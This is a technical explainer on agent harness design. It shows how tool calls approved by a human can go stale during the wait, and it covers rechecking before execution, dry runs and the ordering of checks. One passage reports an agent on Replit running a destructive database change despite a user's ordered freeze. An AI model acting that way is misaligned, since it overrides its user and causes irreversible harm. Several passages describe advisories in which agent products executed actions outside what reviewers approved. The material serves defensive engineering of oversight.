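# Checking an AI agent's tool calls before and after human approval

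## How an approval pause opens a gap between check and action

An AI agent combines a language model, which only writes text, with software that acts on the model's replies. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this software the *harness*. The harness passes requests to the model, performs the actions its replies call for and reports the results back, repeating this until the task is finished. Some actions only read a file, but for those that pay out money or delete records, developers often make the agent stop until a person has approved.

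Other people and programs keep working while an agent waits for approval, so an action that was correct when the reviewer looked at it can be wrong by the time it runs. Developers can guard against this by checking the action before the reviewer sees it and again after approval, just before it runs.

### Tool calls, guardrails and approval requests

A *tool call* is a model's request to run a named function with given arguments. Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so the function runs only if the harness allows it.

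In a hypothetical example, an online shop's support agent can issue refunds of up to 200 euros. A customer paid 240 euros for an order, and at 10:00 the agent proposes to refund 180 euros. The order's database record is at version 7, and this number goes up whenever the record changes. A reviewer's approval arrives at 13:00. The call contains little more than the name of the refund function, the order number and the amount. Its validity depends on the amount paid, the refund limit and the version number, which are stored in the shop's own systems.

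A *tool input guardrail* is an automatic check on the arguments of a tool call. Developers attach it to a tool in the Agents SDK, OpenAI's software kit for building agents. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, it can allow the call to continue to the next guardrail or the tool, reject the call and return a message instead of running the tool, or throw an error that halts the whole run. OpenAI's sample guardrail searches the arguments for a string typical of secret keys and, if it finds one, rejects the call with an instruction to remove the secret. A guardrail for the refund tool would look up the order and compare 180 euros with the sum paid and with the agent's limit, and at 10:00 the call would pass.

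An *approval request* shows a reviewer a paused tool call to approve or reject. In the Agents SDK, it includes the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. Some systems also let the reviewer edit the arguments before approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of the 15 agent systems it compares request approval for one command or call at a time.

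A guardrail tests whether a call satisfies rules written beforehand, while a reviewer judges whether the call should happen at all. The refund of 180 euros is within the limit but could still be a mistake that no limit on amounts would catch, perhaps because the customer's complaint concerns another order or because the shop would rather send a replacement. A reviewer who reads only "refund 180 euros" cannot tell whether the customer paid 240 euros or 140. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also distinguishes automatic checks from approval decisions, though it allows a policy to take the reviewer's place.

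UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* separate four questions about a request: whether the program can interpret its fields, whether the objects it names exist, whether this agent may ask for this effect, and whether a human accepted this exact effect. Code can answer the first three from rules and records, and only the last requires a person's decision. The slides also give an example of an agent acting without such a decision. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database, although its user had repeatedly ordered a freeze. The freeze existed only as instructions to the model, and nobody saw the exact change before it ran.

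### How a run pauses and resumes

In the Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or supply a function that decides for each call. When a call needs approval and no decision has been recorded, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool. The run then returns a list of pending approvals and a *state*, which contains everything the run needs to continue. The application shows the request to a reviewer, records the decision in the state and resumes the run from where it stopped, without a new message from the user.

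No process has to keep running during the pause. The application can save the state to a file, a database or a queue, and another process can load it later. OpenAI designed the JavaScript version of the kit so that a run can wait for long periods with the server off. In Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop*, the agent also saves its state and exits, and the answer comes back through a separate process, for instance from a browser, a button in Slack or a link in an email. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes a similar pause in another software kit, and its reasons for using one include actions that need their environment checked again.

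*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the tool's name, its parameters and the records they refer to, then restores them after approval so that no parameter can change during the wait. The refund call for 180 euros at 10:00 is therefore still for 180 euros at 13:00. But the order record can still move past version 7, and the agent's limit of 200 euros can still change, because neither is part of the call. The design also lets the agent work on other tasks while the approval is pending, so the agent itself can change the records on which its waiting call depends.

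For approvals that "may sit for a while", OpenAI advises storing a version marker for the agent's definitions or the SDK with the saved state, so that an old run resumes on matching code. This protects the run against changes in the software, but an order can also change while the software stays the same.

### Time-of-check to time-of-use

In computer security, this kind of gap is called *time-of-check to time-of-use*, or TOCTOU. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) defines the flaw as a program checking for some characteristic of an object and then taking an action that assumes the characteristic still holds, when it does not. The paper traces the idea to two 1970s research projects, Research Into Secure Operating Systems and Program Analysis, both of which classed it among flaws of timing or synchronisation.

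Their standard example comes from the Unix operating system, where certain programs run with full administrator rights no matter who starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file for an ordinary user. It should write to the file only if that user could have done so without help, and it proceeds in two steps:

1. It calls a function named `access` to find out whether the user may write to a file, say `/tmp/X`.
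2. If the answer is yes, it calls `open` on `/tmp/X` and writes. This call uses the program's own administrator rights, so it would succeed on any file.

Between the two steps, an attacker replaces `/tmp/X` with a link to `/etc/passwd`, the system's password file. The program then writes to a file it did not check. Bishop and Dilger report that several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw in the feature that logs a session to a file.

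The check in this example gave the right answer, and the program passed `open` the same name it had checked, but the object behind that name had changed. An order number in a refund call works similarly, because the refund function looks up the order again when it runs and acts on whatever the record then contains.

Bishop and Dilger distinguish two conditions, and an attacker needs both. The *programming condition* is that the program leaves an interval between two steps, and the later step relies on the earlier one. The *environmental condition* is that someone untrusted can use that interval to change what the earlier step established. If the attacker cannot change the directory that holds the file, the interval does no harm.

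An approval pause meets the programming condition by design, because it puts an interval between the proposal and the act. The environmental condition can be met without an attacker, since anyone with ordinary permission to change the order, or a scheduled program, can make the approval wrong by changing the order while the request waits. Making the records harder to tamper with is therefore only a partial answer, because a shop can't bar its own staff from working on an order during a three-hour wait.

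### From milliseconds to hours

In the file attack, the interval typically lasts milliseconds, and the attacker has to act within it. With an agent, the interval is longer even when no person takes part, because the model has to read one result before it issues the next call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) hand-labelled 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tools. They found 56 in which one call reads something and a later call relies on it staying the same. In the Slack environment, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two calls. When they combined such pairs into one tool that ran as a single operation, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds.

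Agents that operate a web browser have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) deals with pages that change after the agent chooses a button or link but before its click lands, so the click does something different.

Human review makes the interval far longer. The three hours in the refund case come to 10,800 seconds, more than 6,000 times the gap that Lilienthal and Hong measured. Such a wait is not unusually slow, since the reviewer may be in a meeting or at home for the weekend, and a scheduled run that starts at night may have to wait until morning. Fusing the check and the refund into one operation cannot close this gap either, because it would leave no room for review between them. It can shorten only the part of the gap after approval.

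Research on this problem in agents is new. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only two papers under time-of-check to time-of-use, one about successive tool calls and one about browser agents. Neither gap involves a human reviewer. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared later, deals with approval directly. It describes an agent that handles an invoice. The application approves marking the invoice as paid, but somebody puts the vendor on a blocklist before the update runs. The caller and the call have not changed, but the approval no longer fits the state of the task.

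An approval is a *stale approval* when the call would now do something other than what the reviewer accepted, or would break a rule that it met before. This can happen without forgery or reviewer error. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes an approval that can be "authentic yet stale" and proposes repeating the check immediately before the consequential effect. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes in its related work seven recent systems that move enforcement closer to execution.

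### Validate, approve, revalidate, execute

The process has four steps, and each does something the others cannot. In order, they are the check before approval, the reviewer's decision, the check after approval and the action.

1. **Validate.** Code tests the proposed call against the rules and the current records, and only this *first check* can keep an invalid request from reaching a reviewer.
2. **Approve.** A person decides whether the action should happen, including on grounds that no written rule covers.
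3. **Revalidate.** Code tests the approved call again, and only this *recheck* can catch *drift*, meaning any change since the first check that bears on whether the call is valid or on what it does.
4. **Execute.** The tool runs, and only now does the refund leave the shop's account.

The Texas slides show the same sequence in a few lines of code. The program prepares an exact request from a record of the current state, validates it, obtains human approval, verifies that nothing has changed, and then executes the request. The slides list several common misunderstandings, including the belief that an approval stays valid until someone uses it.

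In two research designs, human approval triggers a recheck instead of starting the action directly. In *Right to History* (2026), an approved action goes through the full series of checks again because the agent's status and permissions may have changed during the hold. A marker on the action stops the system from asking for approval a second time. *Faramesh* (2026) treats the approval as new information. The system decides on every action with one function of the action, the policy and the current state. Approval updates the state and the function runs again, so an approved call can still fail. Other software may run its guardrails before the pause, after it or at both points, depending on its design and settings.

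Leaving out the first check mainly wastes time and attention. Suppose the agent had proposed a refund of 280 euros on the order for which the customer paid 240. Without a first check, the request goes straight to a reviewer. If she notices the error, she has done work that a simple comparison of two numbers could have done. If she misses it, the recheck still stops the refund, but at 13:00. A first check would have sent the model an error message at 10:00, and the model could have proposed a correct amount immediately. A reviewer who sees many such requests also has less attention left for the judgement that only she can make.

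Without the recheck, the agent can take wrong actions, such as marking the blocklisted vendor's invoice as paid. The log will correctly show that the call passed its guardrails and that an authorised person approved it. An auditor will have to compare the time of the approval with the time of the blocklisting to see that anything went wrong.

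## What can change while a request waits for approval

The refund of 180 euros passed its first check at 10:00, when the order was at version 7. Suppose that one of three things happens before the approval arrives at 13:00:

- Change A: a colleague refunds 100 euros of the same order, which leaves 140 of the 240 euros refundable.
- Change B: the customer changes the phone number on the order.
- Change C: the customer changes the card on file, and the refund function pays to whatever card is on file when it runs.

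The order record holds the refunds made so far, the phone number and the card, so each change takes it to version 8. After A, another refund, the requested 180 euros is more than the amount left to refund on the order, so the request breaks a rule. After B, a new phone number, the request is as valid as it was before. After C, a new card, the request still passes every rule on amounts, but the money would go to a card the reviewer has never seen. The customer may have lost the old card, or somebody may have broken into the account.

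A and C are drift, but B is not, because a phone number affects neither whether the refund is valid nor what it does. A recheck that compares only version numbers would stop the refund in all three cases. Stopping it after B would be *overblocking*, which means refusing an approved call because of a harmless change during the wait. A recheck that tests only the amount would stop the refund after A but not after C.

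The recheck therefore has to read specific facts. One contributor to a forum thread at Temporal, a company whose software runs long workflows, recommends that each step declare the facts that matter to it, such as the resource's identifier and the version of the relevant policy (*Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*). A fingerprint of the whole system's state would also change for unrelated reasons and cause needless refusals.

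From security advisories, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 flaws that vendors had fixed in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Five were cases of drift, in which something changed between approval and execution. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the collection shows that such failures happen in real products but not how common they are.

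### The state of the target

Change A alters the record that the refund acts on. Similarly, a balance can fall below the amount of a pending transfer, or a shop can sell its last item while an order for it awaits approval.

The recheck has to read the value that the rule depends on, which may not be the obvious one. After change A, the amount the customer paid is still 240 euros, so a recheck that compared 180 with 240 would pass. The recheck needs to compare 180 with the amount paid minus all refunds so far. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, likewise notes that refund rules depend on the customer's recent refunds and on whether the shop has already reimbursed the order.

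Files can change in the same way. In one of the OpenClaw flaws, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote it, and OpenClaw ran the new contents under the old approval. After the fix, OpenClaw compares the script with a record from the time of approval.

### What a name refers to

The *effect* of a call is what it does to the world once software has resolved every name, default and query in it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* lists several ways in which one and the same call can come to have a different effect:

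- An alias can expand differently. A reviewer approves an email to a mailing list with 12 members, and a colleague adds a thirteenth before the agent sends it. The recheck has to read the list's members.
- A query can return different results. "Delete all accounts unused for a year" may match 40 accounts at 10:00 and 55 at 13:00. The recheck has to run the query again and look at the accounts it finds.
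- A default can change. The refund call does not name a card, so the refund function supplies one, and this is how change C redirects the money. The recheck has to find out which card the function would use.
- A pointer can move. An agent asks to install the "latest" version of a program, and developers publish a new version during the wait. The recheck has to read the exact version to which "latest" now points.

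In two of the OpenClaw flaws that Santos-Grueiro describes, a name in the approved request came to refer to something else. In one, a user approved a command that began with a program's name. The operating system looks for programs in a list of directories called PATH, and after PATH changed, the same name started a different program. In the other, a user approved a working directory, and a link in the file system then led to a different one. The second flaw closely resembles the attack on xterm that Bishop and Dilger described 30 years earlier.

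In all of these cases the call's arguments stay the same, so comparing them before and after the wait does not detect the change. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* freezes the arguments, which ensures that the call still refers to the same order, but the card in the order record can still change before 13:00.

### Permissions

An action needs permission when it happens, and that permission can end without changing the record that the action touches. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has prepared a software release when the owner withdraws the only approval for it. The files and their destination stay the same, so a check of their versions passes, and the service publishes a release that nobody currently permits. Jenkins, a program for building and testing software, had a similar fault that let users rerun a job after an administrator had revoked the approval of its script.

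Both the agent's and the reviewer's rights can lapse while a request waits. For example, if the reviewer moves to another department at noon and loses the right to approve refunds, the approval link in her email may still work at 13:00.

An expired credential is a fairly mild problem, because the payment service will normally reject it and the refund will fail. A changed role is harder to notice. If the refund tool runs under the shop's own account, it can still pay refunds after an administrator has revoked the agent's permission to issue them. Similarly, xterm could write to files that its user could not.

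Software can also reuse an outdated permission check by accident. A contributor to *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows* warns about a Temporal feature that stores the result of a step and returns it whenever the workflow replays. If the step was a permission check that returned "authorized", the workflow will keep getting that result after the permission has ended.

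The recheck therefore has to get the current rights of the agent and the reviewer from the system that manages them. It should compare the rights themselves, not their identifiers. An early version of the mechanism in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* required the same identifier at both checks, which proved too strict because the issuing system could replace a permission with an equivalent one under a new identifier.

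The shop has to decide some cases. Suppose the reviewer approves a refund at 13:00, when she is entitled to, and leaves the company at 13:05. If the refund is still in a queue at 13:10, code cannot determine whether her approval should count unless somebody has written a rule for it.

### Rules

A rule can change while the order and everybody's permissions stay the same. If the shop lowers the agent's limit from 200 to 150 euros at noon, the refund of 180 euros is over the limit at 13:00, even though the order is still at version 7. A new prohibition can also block a waiting refund, for instance if the shop stops all refunds to prepaid cards after a fraud.

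In the fifth case of drift among the advisories, the rules changed. GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026) describes actions that waited in a queue for delivery to a node, one of the machines connected to the agent. OpenClaw did not check them against the current command policy on delivery, so an action could still go ahead even if a stricter policy now prohibited it. The fix added a check at delivery. As Santos-Grueiro notes, the node carries out the action somewhat later, so the fix shortened the time between the policy check and the action but did not eliminate it.

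New rules are especially likely to affect broad approvals, because these last longer. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a proposal for discussion and not a standard. It argues that an approval to use a whole class of tools for a session goes stale when the company's policy changes, when the destination changes or when one agent passes the task to another.

To catch a changed rule, the recheck has to read the limit and the prohibitions from where the shop maintains them. A copy saved with the paused run would still contain the old limit of 200 euros. The shop also has to decide which new rules apply to requests already waiting. It would probably want a ban prompted by fraud to apply immediately, but it might apply a lower limit only to refunds that agents propose after noon.

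### The call and the tool

A reviewer may edit the call before approving it. LangChain, a software kit for building agents, allows such edits, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Suppose the reviewer adds 30 euros for shipping, raising the refund from 180 to 210 euros. That is less than the customer paid, but it is over the agent's limit of 200, and the first check covered only the original amount. The shop may want to give reviewers a higher limit than agents, but it still has to check the new amount before sending the money.

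Software can edit a call too. A program between the approval and the tool might round an amount or add a missing currency. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw in how it handled settings for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. After a user approved a server's entry, somebody could edit the command in it, and Cursor would run the edited command without asking again. To catch both kinds of edit, the recheck has to compare the arguments about to run with those the reviewer accepted, and test any new ones.

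The tool can also change while the call stays the same. The saved call identifies the refund function by name, so when the run resumes, the application uses whichever version is then installed. Suppose that while the request is waiting, developers install a new version that expects amounts in cents. A customer whose refund was approved for 180 euros would receive 1.80 euros. If the new version also cancels any items not yet delivered, it would do so without the reviewer having approved the cancellation.

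A change to the tool's *schema*, the formal description of its arguments, often causes an error that developers will notice, such as when the old call lacks a field that the new version requires. A change in behaviour behind the same schema is more dangerous because it causes no error. The recheck therefore has to read a version number or fingerprint of the tool's code as well as its schema. Keeping a version marker with the saved run helps if the marker covers the tool.

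When another company runs a tool, the shop usually can't inspect the code and can compare only the tool's description. Software often skips even that comparison. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes software that checks an MCP tool's stated behavior when it first finds the tool, then reuses the result for every later call. The survey treats this as the same defect as a permission that remains after it is no longer needed, since in both cases software checks once and relies on the result indefinitely.

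### Other work

In change A, two people worked on the same order. Work on different records can also conflict if it draws on the same budget. In Peng's example, a team can spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each transfer passes when checked separately because it would bring the total to 10, but if both go ahead, the team will have spent 11. A check that looks only for changes to the account will miss this conflict because each transfer changes a different account.

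Human review makes conflicts over a shared budget more likely, because other agents can keep spending while a request waits. If the shop allowed 1,000 euros of refunds a day and had paid out 700 by 10:00, a refund of 180 euros would fit. If three refunds of 50 euros on other orders then brought the total to 850, the 180-euro refund would exceed the budget by 30 euros at 13:00. The order would still be at version 7, so a version check would not catch the problem. The recheck has to read the current total for the day, and it should also count refunds that other approved calls are about to make.

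An agent can also invalidate its own request. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models a task on a ticket system in LangChain, and all five put two changes to one ticket into a single message. Both changes were approved when the ticket was at version 7. Nobody else edited the ticket, but the first change moved it to version 8, so the second change was no longer approved for the current version. LangChain still applied the second change in all five cases.

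### The passage of time

Some calls become invalid even though nobody changes anything. A supplier may guarantee a price until noon, or a discount code may expire at midnight. No record gets a new version number when this happens, so the recheck has to compare the deadline with the current time. Peng's design takes the time from the service that holds the records, not from the caller, and reads it again after a request has waited for review.

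The rule also has to specify which time the recheck should use. Suppose the shop accepts refund requests within 30 days of purchase, and the customer asked on the last day. Refusing the refund because the reviewer took until the next morning would be unfair, so the recheck should use the time of the customer's request. For the supplier's price, it should use the time of the purchase.

### Drift within seconds: browser agents

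Drift doesn't need hours. *Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages built for the purpose and five real websites. The changes between looking and acting were of three types:

- The layout changed. For example, a subscription pop-up appeared on top of the link that the agent was about to click.
- The data changed. A ticket's price rose from 500 to 700 dollars, although the agent had instructions to buy only at 600 or less.
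- Something expired, such as a one-time password that the agent had not yet submitted.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three withstood the five layout changes but failed in the remaining nine cases, bringing the total to 125 failures in 140 combinations of agent and case. These three selected links and buttons by their identity in the page's code, whereas the others clicked on a position on the screen, where a pop-up could intercept the click. Selecting the right button did not help when the button stayed in place but the price next to it changed.

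These numbers measure how agents cope with a change, not how often changes occur. The researchers scheduled each change on the nine built pages, and they chose the five websites because the sites' content or layout changes often enough to cause the problem.

The study also tested a remedy in which a monitor records changes to the page's content and layout while the model plans its next step. Immediately before the click, the software checks this record and, if anything has changed, cancels the click and alerts the user. The researchers added this remedy to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each case ten times. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the remedy and in none with it. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference.

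The remedy added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It cut the gap between the last check of the record and the click from roughly ten seconds, spent planning, to about 0.13 seconds. But every test case involved a change that mattered, so the tests didn't measure how often the monitor would stop a click after a harmless change. The researchers acknowledge that it can react to a refreshed advertisement, which would be overblocking, like stopping the refund after change B.

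### How long approvals wait

The three-hour wait for the refund is about 1,000 times as long as those ten seconds of planning. It is hard to say whether three hours is typical, because there seem to be no published measurements of how long agents' approval requests wait. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording waiting times, along with the rates at which reviewers edit and reject requests, as evidence of whether human approval is a real control or a formality.

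Vendors publish the waits they design for. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes an agent that can wait "for hours, days or indefinitely". Cloudflare's documentation for agent developers gives minutes as the typical wait when a tool asks the user a question, and months or years for approvals in long-running workflows. These are expectations, not observations, but they suggest that vendors regard a wait of several hours as ordinary.

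Joshi found that four of the five harnesses tested wait for an answer with no time limit. Without a limit, someone can approve a forgotten request weeks later, based on very old facts. A limit also has a drawback, because if a request counts as refused when it expires, no person made that decision.

A company can measure its own waits by logging when each approval request opens and when the tool runs. The time the tool runs matters more than the time of the decision, because drift can still occur after the decision.

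### The chance of a change during the wait

A simple model gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per hour, and that a request waits for *T* hours. Divide the wait into *n* short slices. Each slice brings a change with a chance of about *rT/n*, so the chance that no slice does is (1 − *rT/n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rT*). The chance of at least one relevant change is therefore

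*P* = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

With one relevant change per eight hours, *r* is 1/8. For a wait of three hours, *rT* is 0.375 and *P* is about 31%. The same rate gives these results for other waits:

| Wait | Chance of at least one relevant change |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.03% |
| 30 minutes | 6% |
| 3 hours | 31% |
| 8 hours | 63% |
| 16 hours | 86% |

For short waits, the chance of a change is close to *rT*, so halving the wait roughly halves the risk. Halving a long wait helps much less. Cutting it from 16 hours to 8 still leaves a 63% chance.

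Only drift, such as changes A and C, counts towards *r*. A shop that counted every new version number would include changes like B and overestimate the risk. If several kinds of drift occur independently, their rates add. For the refund, *r* is the sum of the rates of other refunds on the order, card changes, lowered limits and any other drift. The result is the chance of a change, which may not lead to a loss. The reviewer may reject the request anyway, or the colleague in change A may notice a mistake and reverse the 100 euros before 13:00.

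In the model, changes arrive at a steady rate, which is rarely true in a business. If all three of a day's changes fall within eight working hours, the average over 24 hours is still one per eight hours, but the rate during the working day is three per eight hours. The chance of at least one change during a wait from 10:00 to 13:00 then rises from 31% to 68%. Bursts cause a similar error. If a scheduled program makes all three changes at 02:00, they all fall within an overnight wait and none fall within a wait from 10:00 to 13:00.

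The wait itself may also cause changes. A customer who has heard nothing about a refund for two hours may write to the shop again, and an employee who doesn't know about the pending request may then issue a refund. In such cases, a rate of change calculated from orders without pending requests will be too low.

The formula is no use against an attacker, who chooses when to make the change. In the browser study, the owner of a malicious page only had to schedule a change for the few seconds when the agent was planning. An approval wait gives an attacker hours. Someone who has taken over the customer's account and can see that a refund is pending can change the card at 12:59, even if customers rarely change their cards.

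## Checking the call before a reviewer sees it

When the agent proposes the refund at 10:00, the shop's software has to decide whether to show it to a reviewer. The first check can proceed in seven steps:

1. Parse the arguments against the tool's schema. This catches a missing order number or an amount written in words.
2. Confirm that the target exists, since an order number can have the right format and belong to no order.
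3. Test the caller's authority to issue refunds and to work on this order.
4. Apply the business rules, such as the limit on the agent's refunds.
5. Resolve references by finding out what each name, default and query currently stands for, then apply any rules that depend on the answer.
6. Do a *dry run* if the tool allows one, which means working out what the call would do without doing it.
7. Record what the earlier steps read. Such a record of the relevant state, or of its version number, is a *snapshot*.

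For the refund, the steps give these results:

| Step | Result at 10:00 |
|---|---|
| Parse | Pass: the call contains an order number and an amount of 180 euros |
| Target | Pass: the order exists and is at version 7 |
| Authority | Pass: the agent may issue refunds on this order |
| Rules | Pass: 180 euros is below the limit of 200 and the refundable amount of 240 |
| References | The call names no card, so the refund function would use the one on file |
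| Dry run | 180 euros would go to that card, leaving 60 euros refundable |
| Record | Version 7, refundable amount 240 euros, card identifier, limit 200 euros |

The record contains the values as well as the version number because the version number does not cover the limit. The software should save the payment system's identifier for the card, since two cards can end in the same four digits. It should also read the order once and take every value from that copy, because a change between two reads could produce a record with version 7 and the card from version 8.

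OpenAI gives similar advice for authorised cybersecurity work, such as testing a client's systems for weaknesses. Before each sensitive call, the software should compare the target, the action, the arguments, the caller's identity and the permitted time window with the agreed scope. It should refuse anything outside that scope and pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person to review. In the refund case, the corresponding facts are the order, the refund function, the 180 euros, the support agent's identity and the shop's deadline for refund requests.

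### The order of the steps

Parsing comes first because it needs only the call itself, while the other steps need lookups. Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails*, the documentation of a Java kit for AI applications, recommends putting format checks first and database lookups last. The kit stops at the first failure, so a malformed call never reaches the database. However, the model receives only one error at a time. Developers can avoid this by running all the format checks together and returning every error.

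Checks that follow fixed rules should also run before checks that rely on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a component that uses fixed rules to find unknown tools, missing arguments and wrong data types. It uses language models to judge whether the agent chose a suitable function and whether it invented any values. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests guardrails for agents, treats the violation rates from its own model judge as approximate, partly because the judge can overlook evidence that the software checks.

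The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because if the software returns "no such order" for some numbers and "not permitted" for others, an agent without permission can learn which orders exist. Google's *Authorization checks*, a guideline for designing services, therefore requires services to test authority before they validate anything else. The shop can test whether the agent may issue refunds at all before looking up the order. Permission to work on a particular order may depend on who the customer is, so the shop has to test that after the lookup, and the refusal should read the same whether the order is missing or forbidden.

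Some rules can't be applied until step 5. For example, the software can't enforce a ban on refunds to prepaid cards until it has identified the card the refund would use. Rules about file paths have the same problem. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* uses the example of an agent that may write only inside the directory `/workspace`. A guardrail that checks only the beginning of the path would accept `/workspace/../etc/passwd`, which leads to the system's password file, so the sample code resolves the path before checking it.

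### Why the first check must not have side effects

The reviewer may reject the refund, the model may submit several versions of it, and the software will repeat many of the tests after approval. If a test emailed the customer or reserved money, it would do so every time it ran, even for a refund that is never issued.

Some side effects are easy to miss. One of Quarkiverse's sample guardrails takes a slot from a rate limiter, which restricts how often a user can call a tool. If the shop allowed ten refunds an hour, a refund checked twice would use two of the ten slots. A better design would count the free slots during the first check and take one only when the refund runs. Several waiting refunds could then pass the first check when only one slot is free, so the recheck would have to confirm that a slot is still available.

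When the developers of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, added dry runs, they had to change built-in checks that can have side effects so that these checks handled dry runs correctly. The design document, *KEP-576*, lists such checks, including those for resource quotas and rate limits.

Running the check with read-only credentials offers further protection, because a faulty check then cannot issue a refund. Shopify's *SuggestedRefund*, which previews a refund, requires only permission to read orders. Wix's similar *Calculate Refund* requires the "Manage Orders" permission, so a shop using it may have to run the check with broader rights.

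The first check still has to write its log, the snapshot and a count of failed attempts, but these writes don't affect the order or the customer's money.

### Dry runs

A dry run can reveal effects that are hard to predict from the arguments. Some services offer one as an option on the real request, such as the `validate_only` field described in Google's *Change validation*. When a caller sets this field, the service performs the same permission checks and validation as for a live request, and it must refuse if it finds that the live request would fail. Otherwise it returns the response the live request would have produced, except for anything that cannot exist yet, such as an automatically generated identifier.

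Other services offer a separate preview. Shopify's preview gives a suggested amount, the maximum refundable amount and the payment methods it would use. Wix's preview breaks the amount down into tax, discounts and subtotals, and reports whether the items can be refunded. A shop without such a service can write its own function to calculate the amount and find the card, provided that the refund function uses the same code. Otherwise, developers could change one function and forget the other.

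A third method is to run the action for real where the software can undo it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies this to coding agents, which run commands in a container, an isolated environment on a computer. The system saves the container's state, runs the proposed command and records which files, processes and network connections it touched. An approver then judges a report of these effects. If the approver blocks the command, the system restores the saved state and tells the agent why. Restoring the container cannot recall data that has already left it, so the system cuts off outgoing network access and reports any attempted connection. A refund is a poor fit for this method because its main effect, the payment, happens outside the shop's systems.

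A dry run can pass even though the real action would fail or do more than expected. Knative, which runs applications on Kubernetes, does not contact external systems during a dry run, so it skips the step that finds which exact version of a program a name such as "latest" refers to. Similarly, a refund preview that never contacts the bank cannot show that the bank will reject the payment.

A database can make changes beyond the one requested. In the invoice example from Zhang and colleagues, a trigger (a rule stored in the database) also creates a notification that nobody approved. A preview that calculates only the requested change would miss it. Running the update inside a transaction and then cancelling it can reveal such extra changes, if the software records every table they might affect.

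Asking the model to list its intended changes is a weak substitute for a dry run. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tried this with three models on 115 tasks, adding only an instruction to list all planned changes before making them. The share of tasks with unwanted side effects fell from 18.3% to 13.0% for GPT-5.4, from 25.2% to 20.0% for Kimi K2.5 and from 24.3% to 13.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Only the last reduction was statistically significant. Completion rates also fell by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The list came from the same model that had chosen the changes, and no software enforced it.

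### What a pass is worth

The first check stops calls that cannot succeed from reaching reviewers. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs chemistry experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before the approval panel appears, software checks that the instrument can carry out the settings in the proposed method, so the scientist can concentrate on whether the experiment is worth running.

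The check also provides facts for the approval request. Instead of "refund 180 euros", the reviewer can read that the customer paid 240 euros, that the shop has refunded nothing yet and which card would receive the money. These facts should come from the shop's code, not from the agent's description of its own call. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the outcome a person approves. In one of their examples, a customer asks to cancel the unshipped items in an order. The application uses the order's records and the shop's rules to work out which items to cancel and how much to refund. If the agent derived the expected outcome from its own call, any mistake in the call would also appear in that outcome, and the two would match.

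A pass at 10:00 shows only that the refund met the rules at that time, so the software should never store the result as permission to run the refund later. Knowing a valid order number isn't permission either. The Model Context Protocol specification treats an identifier, such as a shopping basket's, only as a name and advises servers to check the caller's authority on every call.

### When the first check fails

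If a call fails a check, the software can return a message so that the model can correct the call, or it can stop the run. A message is appropriate for an ordinary mistake that the model can fix. If the model proposes a refund of 280 euros, the message might be "The amount exceeds the 240 euros still refundable on this order."

A model that isn't told why its call was rejected tends to repeat the mistake. The Model Context Protocol proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors* describes a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. The tool's schema can specify a date's format but can't require the date to be in the future. When a user gave only a day and month, the code editor Cursor typically sent a date in 2024. The application received the error but did not pass it to the model, and Cursor made the same call three times. The proposal, since accepted, was to return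 such errors as tool results, which the model can read.

Stopping is better when another attempt cannot help or would be dangerous. If the agent requests a refund on the order of a customer who is not part of the conversation, someone may have manipulated it, and a helpful message would assist the attacker. The software should also *fail closed*, which means refusing the action when a check cannot be completed, for example because the order database is down. Refusing at 10:00 wastes little work because nobody has spent time on the request yet.

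The right response is less clear when the user lacks permission. Quarkiverse recommends stopping the run for authorisation failures, but its own sample guardrail returns a message to the model when the user lacks the required role. Either can be right. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds can still pass the customer to an employee if the message explains why the call failed. Pydantic's kit separates a message that refuses the call from one that asks the model to try again, and a refusal is the right choice here. By default, OpenAI's ready-made GuardrailAgent also rejects an offending call and lets the agent continue, though developers can make it halt instead.

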